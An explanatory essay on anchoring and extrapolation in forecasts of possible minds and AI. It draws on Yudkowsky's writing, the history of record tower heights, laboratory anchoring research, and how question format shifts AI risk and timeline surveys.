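# Anchoring and extrapolation in forecasts of the range of possible intelligences

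## The forecast and the examples it rests on

A forecast of the range of possible intelligences is an estimate of what minds could exist, evolved or built, beyond those already known. Every forecaster starts from the same few examples: humans, other animals and, more recently, AI systems that learned largely from human writing. These minds resemble one another for reasons that need not apply to other minds, so a forecaster may overestimate how closely other possible minds would resemble them.

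Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the best-known statement of the worry that forecasters stay too close to known cases. It appears in his two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. But staying close to known cases is often right, because a forecaster who discarded them would have very little left to reason from. It is hard to tell sound caution from a failure of imagination.

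### Height, variety and arrival

Forecasts of future minds tend to conflate three questions: how capable a mind could be on a given measure (height); how many kinds of mind could exist, with different profiles of ability and motive (variety); and when any of them will arrive.

How capable minds can be, how much they can vary, and when AI will reach a given level are separate questions. Minds far above the human level may be possible but all work in much the same way, or a huge number of strange minds may be possible with none better at science than a good human scientist. Either way, such minds could arrive in ten years or in five hundred, because dates depend on money, research effort and luck as well as on what is possible. Someone who expects AI to turn out "like a very clever person, by mid-century" has answered all three questions at once, and evidence for one part of that answer may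 not support the others.

Common definitions encourage the mixing. The cognitive scientists Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system whose general capabilities exceed those of the average human across nearly all domains. That is a sensible milestone to forecast a date for, but it measures capability relative to humans and takes its list of domains from what humans do. It would therefore be a poor fit for a mind with a very different profile of abilities, however capable that mind was.

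### The minds on record

Animals come in millions of species, but they share ancestors, and evolution preserves old mechanisms once other parts depend on them. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter on AI, gives the example of homeotic genes, which control the layout of an embryo's body. Many of these genes are the same in humans and fruit flies. ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with energy, has barely changed in two billion years.

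Humans are the only known species with advanced technology. There are eight billion of them, but according to the same draft they are very alike, so they provide far fewer than eight billion independent examples of what a mind can be. If a complex mental faculty needed ten genes working together, and each gene were present in half the population independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) would have the complete faculty. That is too few for natural selection to build on it. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species that reproduces sexually, and individuals differ mostly in the details.

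AI systems are only partly a new source of examples. The large language models behind today's chatbots first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and much of their later training rewards answers that people approve of. Some programs depend less on human examples. AlphaZero, for instance, mastered chess by playing against itself without studying human games, but it played only board games. When a chatbot reasons or jokes like a person, the reason may be that minds in general tend to do so, or only that the chatbot had human examples to copy.

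The resemblance can still be informative, to a degree that depends on how the future mind comes to exist. Shanahan (2015) pointed out in *Minds Like Ours* that an AI built from first principles would use methods that are hard to predict, but that there are other routes to human-level AI. If engineers set out to build something humanlike, the human case is good evidence about what they will get.

### When an example is evidence and when it is an anchor

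Interpolation means estimating within the region that the observed cases cover, and extrapolation means estimating outside it. A forecast about a mind whose memory falls between a chimpanzee's and a human's is an interpolation, but it becomes an extrapolation if the memory exceeds any human's. A forecast is also an extrapolation when each trait is within the known range but the combination has never been observed. For example, no known mind combines a human's command of language with an ant's attachment to its colony.

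A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to predict it. Davies and Roy-Stang describe the standard procedure for planning a project, which is to find at least five similar earlier projects, make a distribution from them, and take an estimate from it, such as the median. A forecaster applying this procedure to species that developed advanced technology would have only one case, humans.

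An anchor is a value or example that someone considers before making a judgement, and towards which the judgement may then shift. An anchor may also be excellent evidence, so calling something an anchor does not imply that anyone has made a mistake. The anchoring effect is only the amount by which the anchor moves the estimate further than its weight as evidence justifies.

In a simple case, a forecaster holds an estimate m and then sees an example with the value a. If the example deserves a weight w between 0 and 1, the warranted new estimate is m + w(a − m). Suppose the forecaster's initial uncertainty follows a bell curve with variance T, and examples of this sort scatter around the true value with variance V. Then w = T / (T + V), so the example deserves more weight if the forecaster knew little beforehand or if such examples tend to fall close to the true value.

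Take an engineer who has worked out from the properties of iron that the tallest practical tower is about 400 metres, and who then learns that the tallest structure standing is 169 metres high. Say this news deserves a weight of 0.2. The engineer should come down to about 354 metres. An engineer who comes down to 250 has overshot by 104 metres, and those 104 metres are the anchoring effect. One who stays at 400 has made the opposite mistake and thrown evidence away. (Psychologists like to use random numbers as anchors because w is then zero and any movement at all is an error.)

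A standing tower proves that towers of its height are possible, so it sets a lower bound on how tall towers can be. It is evidence of an upper bound only to the extent that people have tried to build higher and failed, and then only for the methods they tried. Likewise, human intelligence proves that minds can be at least that intelligent, but treating it as roughly the maximum requires a further argument.

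Disputes about anchoring in this field are so hard to settle because nobody can look up w for a mind unlike any yet seen. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving two groups of forecasters the same facts about chimpanzees and chatbots, in opposite orders. If their estimates then differ systematically, the evidence cannot explain the difference, because both groups had all of it.

### Masonry towers before the steel frame

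For millennia, the trend in the height of the tallest structures was a good guide to future records, but it failed within five years. The Great Pyramid of Giza stood about 147 metres high when new, around 2560 BC. Medieval spires overtook it, and Lincoln Cathedral, by the traditional figure, reached 160 metres in 1311. The Washington Monument, a stone obelisk, took the record in 1884 at 169 metres. The record had risen by 22 metres in some 4,400 years.

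A forecaster in 1884 who drew a straight line from the height of Lincoln Cathedral to that of the Washington Monument would have predicted a rise of about 1.6 metres a century and a record of about 170 metres in 1931. The wrought-iron Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889. The steel-framed Empire State Building opened in 1931 at 1,250 feet (381 metres), according to Smithsonian Magazine, more than twice the forecast.

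Knowledge of materials would have shown that 169 metres was not the limit of what stone can bear in compression. The pressure at the base of a uniform column equals density times gravity times height, whatever the column's width. Granite that withstands 100 megapascals could therefore carry a column of itself nearly four kilometres high before the base crushed. Real masonry has weaker joints and needs wide safety margins, but the gap is large enough to allow for both. Wind is a more pressing problem, because it bends a tower and pulls the windward side apart. Mortared stone resists pulling very poorly, so the builder has to add weight to hold the joints shut. Iron and steel resist pulling about as well as crushing. An engineer who knew this could see that the old record reflected a method of building, and that a metal frame would allow taller towers.

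Nobody could have got such a warning from the heights themselves. The Home Insurance Building in Chicago, which many historians count as the first skyscraper, went up in 1885. It was 42 metres tall, a quarter of the height of the Washington Monument, so it would not have appeared on a chart of record heights.

The old trend still held for churches, however. Ulm Minster reached 161.5 metres in 1890, and the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, now the tallest church in the world, reached its full height of 172.5 metres only in February 2026. The forecaster of 1884 would have gone wrong by generalizing from one kind of tower to all towers.

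Even the size of a surprise depends on the class used for comparison. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* measures each jump in height by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. The Burj Khalifa was about 30 years ahead of the trend for freestanding structures and 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings.

Materials science would not have supplied a date either, because it can be used to calculate how tall a structure could stand, but not when somebody will pay for it and find tenants. By the same crushing calculation as for granite, a steel column could support its own weight up to a height of about three kilometres, while the Burj Khalifa stands at 830 metres.

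### Where the worry was first set out

Forecasters of minds are in a worse position than that engineer. Yudkowsky observed that they have neither actuarial statistics for AI, like those that give the yearly odds of an asteroid strike, nor a precise and well-confirmed model that could rule outcomes out. They have to rely on judgement instead, and many biases have a stronger effect when information is sparse.

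Yudkowsky's chapter on judgement, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), covers ten sources of error, and its discussion of floods is the most relevant here. Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains turn down cheap insurance because they are "prisoners of their experience". They plan for nothing worse than the worst flood they remember, although that flood shows only that floods can be at least that bad. A draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), adds that dams and levees can increase the average yearly damage, because people relax and build when floods become rarer.

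The draft also shows how the form of a question can narrow the range given in answer. In its example, an invented expert on an explosive first gives a best guess of 4,000 terawatts for the radio signal that would set it off, then gives bounds of 500 and 80,000 terawatts. The expert says ten terawatts is impossible. Yudkowsky argues that someone who starts from a best guess and moves outwards until the numbers sound implausible will usually stop too early. Fiction can also supply the starting point, as when a news story about AI mentions the *Terminator* films as though they were a precedent.

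The companion chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), argues that people evolved to predict other people by putting themselves in the other's place, and that they mistakenly do the same with things that are not people. This leads them to underestimate how varied minds can be, since humans may occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds. The chapter's draft also discusses levels of intelligence. The word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, and so of differences within the human range (the span between the least and the most capable humans), but on Yudkowsky's account that whole range is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human.

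These ideas predate 2008. Yudkowsky sent both chapters to several mailing lists in June 2006, in *Two draft papers*, and his earlier monograph *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* already analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a later restatement on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the machine as a second anchor. It warns against picturing AI either as a person or as a mere machine, like a runaway lawnmower.

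The evidence for anchoring in the 2008 chapters comes from floods, supermarket signs and laboratory questions. The claim that anchoring also distorts forecasts about minds is an inference from this evidence, though a reasonable one. Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases tend to find them in their opponents. The charge of anchoring is easy to make against either side, since sceptics about superintelligence may be anchored on humans and enthusiasts on the last few years of chatbots.

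Davies and Roy-Stang extended Yudkowsky's list to twenty main headings. They added normalcy bias, the expectation that events will go on as they normally do. They also gave a separate section to the representativeness heuristic, which is judging by resemblance to a typical case. Their example is a policymaker who assesses the safety of AI in general with one popular chatbot in mind. They say that considering more systems helps, but perhaps not enough, because the most exceptional systems may matter orders of magnitude more than typical ones.

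They illustrate anchoring with a hypothetical case. Someone who would otherwise have predicted that AGI would arrive in 2200 is first asked whether it will come before 2050, says no, and then guesses 2081. By the test above, the whole 119-year shift is an anchoring effect if the questioner chose 2050 arbitrarily, but some of the shift is warranted if the year came from a careful study.

Yudkowsky reports that paying people for accuracy made little or no difference to anchoring, but Davies and Roy-Stang cite a 2016 forecasting experiment in which payment reduced it. They also recommend that forecasters write down reasons why the anchor is irrelevant to the answer. They chose the biases they cover from the literature for their relevance to AI, and ran no experiments of their own. They list whether a year like 2050 anchors AI experts' forecasts as a question still to be tested.

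## Anchoring in the laboratory

In most laboratory studies of anchoring, participants estimate simple quantities, such as the length of a river or the value of a house. These studies have an advantage over studies of real forecasts because the experimenter picks the anchor and so usually knows how much weight it deserves.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants. They first asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Yudkowsky retells the experiment in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay that introduced many readers interested in AI to the idea.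 (The figure today is 28%, or 54 members out of 193.)

The same 1974 paper describes a task in which nobody supplied an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from one to eight, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the product written as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and 2,250 among those who saw it written from 8 down. Presumably they multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is smaller in the ascending version. Only the gap between the groups is good evidence of anchoring, since people may underestimate long products for other reasons. But the task resembles forecasting more than the wheel does, because the students started from a correct partial result and did not go far enough beyond it.

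Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, gave researchers a standard way to measure the effect. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without any anchor. The experimenter then takes the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for two new groups, so that anchors for different questions are about equally extreme. The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' medians divided by the difference between the anchors:

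index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Most results fall between the two, according to *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*, which applies the index to shoppers. In one question, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked for the length of the Mississippi. The calibration group's median estimate was 800 miles. The median was 300 after an anchor of 70 and 1,500 after an anchor of 2,000, which gives an index of 0.62.

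In the formula for a warranted estimate, m + w(a − m), w is the weight that the anchor a deserves. Suppose everyone starts from the same initial estimate m but gives the anchor a weight u instead. The two groups' estimates then differ by u times the distance between the anchors, so the index equals u. For a wheel of fortune, w is zero, so the whole index of 0.36 is error. If the anchor is the asking price of a house, part of the index may reflect sound inference.

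### How large the effect is and when it disappears

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026) pooled 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The average was a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow bell curves, a g of 0.825 means that a random person from the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time.

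Averages of published results tend to overstate effects because journals publish positive findings more readily than null ones. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the anchoring effect was still large after they corrected for it. An earlier preprint of their work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction from this correction as small. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which psychologists around the world repeated 13 well-known experiments, put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to about 5,000 people and also found strong anchoring.

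However, results vary widely around this average. Schley and Weingarten estimate that nearly 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The effect shrinks or vanishes if the anchor is a random number, if it belongs to a different dimension (such as a length before a question about weight), or if people see it in passing without comparing it with anything. It also tends to be smaller when experimenters pay for accuracy or use a technique to reduce bias.

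The evidence is weakest for incidental anchors, which are numbers seen in passing. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that the model number of a smartphone, P17 or P97, affected estimates of how well it would sell. A much larger replication found no such effect. Replication Index, a blog that checks psychological findings for signs of publication bias, concludes that the published evidence for incidental anchoring cannot be taken at face value. These experiments therefore do not support the claim that a forecaster is anchored by a novel about robots they happen to have read, unless they go on to compare future AI with the robots.

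Anchoring has a smaller effect on the prices people name than on their answers to general-knowledge questions. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of what people would pay for a good or accept in exchange for it. The overall effect was moderate, and smaller than in the early reports that made it famous.

The same group of people can respond to anchors in opposite ways on different questions. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, 363 people answered two estimation questions with anchors. Their average answer to one question was 14.9 after a low anchor and 64.4 after a high one. On the other question, the average was 49.0 after the low anchor and 34.7 after the high one, the opposite of the usual anchoring effect.

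### Why people stay close to an anchor

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. In the version Epley and Gilovich developed from 2001 onwards, a person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away from it in steps until a value seems plausible. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, knowing that vodka freezes at a lower temperature than water. If every value from −10°C to −30°C seems plausible to them, they stop at about −10°C, although the middle of that range would better reflect what they know.

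On this account, the error depends on the width of the plausible range. A person who knew enough to narrow the range to between −18°C and −22°C would stop at −18°C, only two degrees from its middle. Lee and Morewedge (2021) call this width "noise" and argue that anchoring grows with it. If they are right, anchoring could be large in forecasts of unknown minds, where a careful person's plausible range may span several orders of magnitude.

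Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned the explanation into a formula to test it. The distance moved from the anchor equals the number of steps completed times the length of a step, up to some maximum number of steps. If each step takes two seconds and covers 100 kilometres, a person with five seconds completes two steps and moves 200 kilometres, while someone with ten seconds completes five and moves 500. Less time should therefore leave estimates closer to the anchor.

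Four studies, with 898 participants in all, tested whether time pressure changes the effect of anchors. Each was preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and planned analyses were recorded in advance. In the first study, 180 people estimated river lengths after seeing anchors that were half or twice the true value. The anchors moved estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometres, and a two-minute limit on the whole questionnaire made no significant difference. In the last study, 368 people estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat. A seven-second limit cut the average response time from about ten seconds to four, but the anchors again had a large effect that did not depend on the time limit.

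The middle two studies changed the form of the answer, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. When 290 people marked the distance between two cities on a line, with 4 to 22 seconds for each, they adjusted too far from the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 kilometres lowered their estimates by about 56 kilometres. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid, a hint had no detectable effect on their choices. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero.

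These results are strong evidence against the idea that people move steadily away from an anchor and stop when time runs out, but they do not rule out every kind of adjustment. People in a hurry may take the same steps faster, and participants in the city study always had to answer in the last two seconds, no matter how long they had been thinking. Röseler and colleagues think the most promising replacement is a model in which people move back and forth.

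Other tests of the idea that adjustment takes effort give mixed results. Yik and colleagues (2019), in *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, found more anchoring under time pressure, but the participants were judging the feelings of characters in stories, and the anchors were not numbers. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that waking people at night did not make them more prone to anchoring. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, replicated three well-known studies with 657 people. They found strong anchoring, but it did not vary with how much people enjoyed thinking or whether they had a distracting second task. But in a preregistered study of 1,968 people, reported in Schley and Weingarten's preprint, this kind of mental load affected anchoring.

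The theory of selective accessibility explains anchoring through memory. When someone considers whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, they look for reasons it might be about that long, and recall the states it crosses and the steamboats. When they then estimate its length, these memories come to mind most easily, and they suggest a long river. An anchor of 70 miles would have brought different memories to mind. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, predicted from this theory that the anchor should have no effect if the final question would have brought the same memories to mind without the comparison. Their results supported the prediction.

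More direct tests have not supported the theory. Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2000 that people who compared the average price of a German car with a high figure were quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments that did not find this effect and a fifth, using another method, that also failed to support the theory. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (Bahník, 2021), people compared a category with an anchor and then named an example of the category. Their examples did not match the anchors. Anchoring itself remained strong throughout this work, so the results count only against the theory's explanation of it.

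In 2012 Frederick and Mochon proposed the scale distortion theory, in which an anchor changes how people use numbers but not what they believe about the object. After someone has thought about a 20-pound raccoon, 1,000 pounds sounds enormous, so they may give a giraffe a lower weight in pounds without picturing a smaller giraffe. The effect should therefore vanish when people answer on a different scale, and Frederick and Mochon found that it did. The theory is hard to reconcile with a 2001 experiment by Mussweiler in which an anchor still affected estimates a week later, although people in that experiment were not exposed to other anchors in the meantime.

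If anchors only distort scales, someone who has just been discussing chimpanzees might give a future AI a lower score out of 100 and still picture the same machine. The remedy would be to ask for the forecast in concrete terms, such as what problems the machine could solve.

Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons suggested in 2019 that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one of their seven studies, participants were less likely to move at least six units from the anchor when six was the maximum than when fifteen was, even though the maximum gave no information about the answer. Extremeness aversion can operate alongside the other mechanisms, because it explains only why people stop adjusting, not how they search. The finding also suggests that the largest option on a questionnaire can hold estimates down.

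Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) argue that anchoring can be a rational use of limited time. In their model, as *Pause before action* explains it, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and accepts or rejects it at random, with acceptance more likely the more probable the new value is relative to the current one. The estimate sometimes moves backwards, but over many steps it comes to reflect what the person believes. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model in which anchoring appears if the process stops after too few steps to offset the starting point.

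Suppose each step removes a tenth of the remaining bias on average. After ten steps, 35% of the original bias is left (0.9 to the tenth power). The next ten steps would remove only another 23 percentage points, and the ten after that about 8. Each step takes the same amount of time, so eventually another step is not worth taking, and a sensible person stops with some bias remaining. That point comes later when errors have worse consequences.

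Lieder and colleagues found, as the account predicts, that people relied more on anchors when taking longer was penalized more heavily. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike ordinary anchoring experiments that the result may reflect something other than anchoring. If the account is right, unlimited time would only bring a forecaster's estimate into line with their existing beliefs, and those beliefs may themselves rest too heavily on the minds they know.

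None of these explanations is clearly the best. Several may be correct, each for different tasks, which would fit the large variation that Schley and Weingarten found. This uncertainty is a practical problem because each explanation implies a different way to reduce anchoring.

### Estate agents, judges and doctors

Anchoring also affects people with relevant experience, so it matters for expert forecasts. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale took estate agents in Arizona to see a house and gave them packets of information that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The anchoring index, calculated from these averages, is 0.41. For business students with no experience of property, it was only slightly higher, at 0.48, although the agents were much more likely to deny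 that the asking price had influenced them.

An asking price is normally evidence of a house's value, because sellers and their agents know things about the house that a visitor cannot see. Some of the 0.41 may therefore be warranted. The same may be true in sentencing, where a court may have reasons to consider a demand. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004), in *Anchoring effect*, report that experienced trial judges gave sentences almost eight months longer after a demand for 34 months than after a demand for 12, an index of about 0.35.

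Englich, Mussweiler and Strack ruled out this excuse in 2006 by having German legal professionals throw dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Those who threw 9 gave an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who threw 3.

A later meta-analysis of legal decisions, summarised by Palo Alto University, found an anchoring effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies that had a control group without an anchor, and 0.91 in studies without such a group. It also found signs of publication bias and preliminary evidence that legal expertise may alter the effect. The evidence that anchors affect lawyers is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect in any famous experiment.

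An anchor that changes a person's estimate may not change their decision. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers strongly affected doctors' probability estimates, even when the doctors were accountable for their answers. But the doctors chose the same treatments whichever anchor they had seen.

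Whether expertise protects people from anchoring remains unclear. In *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, Mayer trained some participants in a perceptual estimation task before introducing anchors. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people, the trained participants showed less anchoring than the untrained. Schley and Weingarten's preprint also reports less anchoring among people with more knowledge. By contrast, *What have I just done?* found that anchors affected people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of others' behaviour.

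Most of these results fit the interpretation that expertise helps when it narrows the range of plausible answers. An estate agent may know the local market well and still be unable to say whether a particular house is worth $68,000 or $75,000. Training with feedback on the task itself helps more, but nobody can train on examples of minds that do not exist yet, even if they know a lot about existing ones.

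### Whether some people resist anchors

Psychologists cannot reliably identify the people who are least prone to anchoring, so we cannot simply ask those people for forecasts. A measure is reliable if it ranks people in much the same order each time. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found very low reliability in most tasks. In the few tasks with acceptable reliability, they doubted that the scores measured anchoring at all.

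Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, gave the same people repeated questions in a modified procedure and obtained fairly reliable scores for susceptibility to anchoring, but these had little to do with intelligence or personality. Schindler, Querengässer and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships*, also found little connection with personality. Their anchors did affect people's guesses. The average guess at Leonardo da Vinci's year of birth was 1487 with one anchor and 1616 with another.

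Anchoring can have a strong average effect even when individual scores are useless, because an anchor may move nearly everyone's answers on some questions while the differences between people are mostly noise. Giving a particular forecaster a few such questions therefore can't show that they are especially prone to anchoring. Nor does a forecaster's intelligence show that they are resistant to it.

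### What reduces the effect

Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. In the replications by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, participants who had been warned were anchored as strongly as those who had not. The evidence on payment is mixed. Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in published studies that paid people for accuracy, which agrees with the 2016 experiment that Davies and Roy-Stang cite. But payment made no difference in the preregistered study in Schley and Weingarten's preprint. That study deserves more weight on this point because an experimenter who varies payment within one study can hold everything else constant, while studies that offer payment differ from other studies in many ways.

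The technique of considering the opposite has better support. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer brought a used car to German mechanics and dealers, mentioned either 2,800 or 5,000 marks as its possible value, and asked what it was worth. They first asked some of the experts for reasons the figure might be wrong, and those experts' valuations depended less on the anchor. The newer preregistered study also found that debiasing techniques reduced anchoring.

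Mussweiler and colleagues designed the exercise to counteract selective accessibility by making people recall facts that do not fit the anchor. The theory has since failed its most direct tests, but the exercise may work for another reason. For instance, listing objections could make a large adjustment feel less extreme.

In forecasts about minds, the exercise has to go in both directions. Forecasters who start from human intelligence could list reasons why a future mind might differ from it in ability or motive, while those who start from an imagined superintelligence could list reasons why real minds might fall short of it. Neither list determines how far to move the estimate. If the anchor was good evidence, arguing hard against it may also push the estimate too far away from it.

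### From rivers and prices to unknown minds

Estimating the likelihood of nuclear war is more like making a forecast about unknown minds than estimating the length of a river is. In his chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the psychologist Scott Plous describes giving several versions of a survey on this likelihood to more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. He chose the subject because most people had already thought about it and cared about it a great deal. People who first considered a low probability still gave lower estimates than people who first considered a high one.

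Plous could detect anchoring by comparing the groups, even though nobody could look up the right answer to his question. Without that answer, nobody can tell which group came closer to the truth, or whether a remedy made the forecasts more accurate as well as less dependent on the anchor.

The other differences are harder to dismiss. In most experiments, the experimenter provides the anchor, and participants have a few seconds to answer and little reason to care about accuracy. Someone forecasting future minds supplies their own starting point, as the students did with their partial products, and may work on the forecast for months. Schley and Weingarten also found weaker effects for random anchors, so people may rely more on an example they take seriously than on a random number.

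The laboratory evidence for anchoring is strongest for forecasts that start from a figure, such as a date or a probability, and weaker for those that start from a known mind. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* reports a small experiment that tested anchors without numbers. People compared the average Czech with "a very heavy person" or "a very light person" before estimating the average Czech's weight, and the median estimate was 65 kilograms in both groups.

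## Anchoring in forecasts of technology and AI

People who forecast AI usually answer questions written by someone else, which come with a scale for the answer and often with examples. Researchers have varied these features, sometimes at random, to see how much the answers change. They have also compared old forecasts with what happened, although a forecast can be wrong for many reasons besides anchoring. Almost all of this evidence concerns when AI will reach some level of capability or how dangerous it will be, so it bears only indirectly on how capable or varied minds could be.

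### Percentages and odds

The elicitation format of a forecast is the wording, scale and examples used to ask for it. In one case, changing the format lowered people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) estimated the risk of global disasters and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5%.

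In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample the question in a different way. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

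The institute had changed both the scale and the examples, and either could explain the drop. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 in 100. Odds have no such lower limit, and people mostly meet them in connection with rare events such as winning a lottery. The examples also gave people other events to compare with extinction. Someone who thought extinction less likely than a given baby becoming president had to write a number above 10 million, and the median answer was only slightly above that.

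Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought it was the scale, while another suspected the rare examples and proposed testing two new conditions. One group would see the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would see odds with more common events, such as a die landing on five. A full test would have four groups, one for each combination of answer scale (percentages or odds) and examples (with or without the rare events).

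Even then, nobody would know which figure was closer to what people believed. The chance of dying from lightning is no evidence about extinction, but the list may have taught people how to express a small probability. Someone who meant "extremely unlikely" and wrote 5% may have noticed that 5% is one in twenty, in which case the original question produced the error. Many respondents may also have had no settled belief about extinction and made up an answer from the material they were given.

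It is unknown whether experts would respond the same way. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

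AI researchers answer consistently when the wording of a question changes but the scale stays the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of these researchers reports that, in 2023, three versions of a question about extinction or similar outcomes got a median answer of 5%, and a fourth got 10%. The versions differed in details such as whether they set a limit of 100 years, but all of them asked for percentages, so the similar answers do not rule out an effect of the scale.

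### Two ways to ask for a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers since 2016 when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". It defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues.

Half of the respondents to this question estimated the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the fixed-years answers implied a date about 20 years later than the fixed-probabilities answers. AI Impacts assigned the framings at random, so a difference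 in what the two groups knew is unlikely to explain the gap.

Anchoring could produce this gap if the mention of 40 years pulls dates later in one group, the mention of 90% pulls probabilities higher in the other, or both. But the framings also differ in what they assume. A researcher has to picture something happening to name the year when it becomes 90% likely, while one who doubts it will happen at all can answer 0% for all three years when asked for probabilities.

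Some of the gap may come from the analysis. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose a researcher gives a chance of about 5% in 10 years, 11% in 20 and 20% in 40. An exponential curve through these points reaches 50% after about 124 years. A log-logistic curve, which rises more slowly at the far end, can fit the same answers to within a fraction of a percentage point and reach 50% after nearly 150 years. Both dates are extrapolations, because the researcher's answers stop at 40 years.

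### Tasks and occupations

A much larger gap appears when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but researchers have always forecast it decades later. The table shows when the combined forecast for each reached a 50% chance.

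| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

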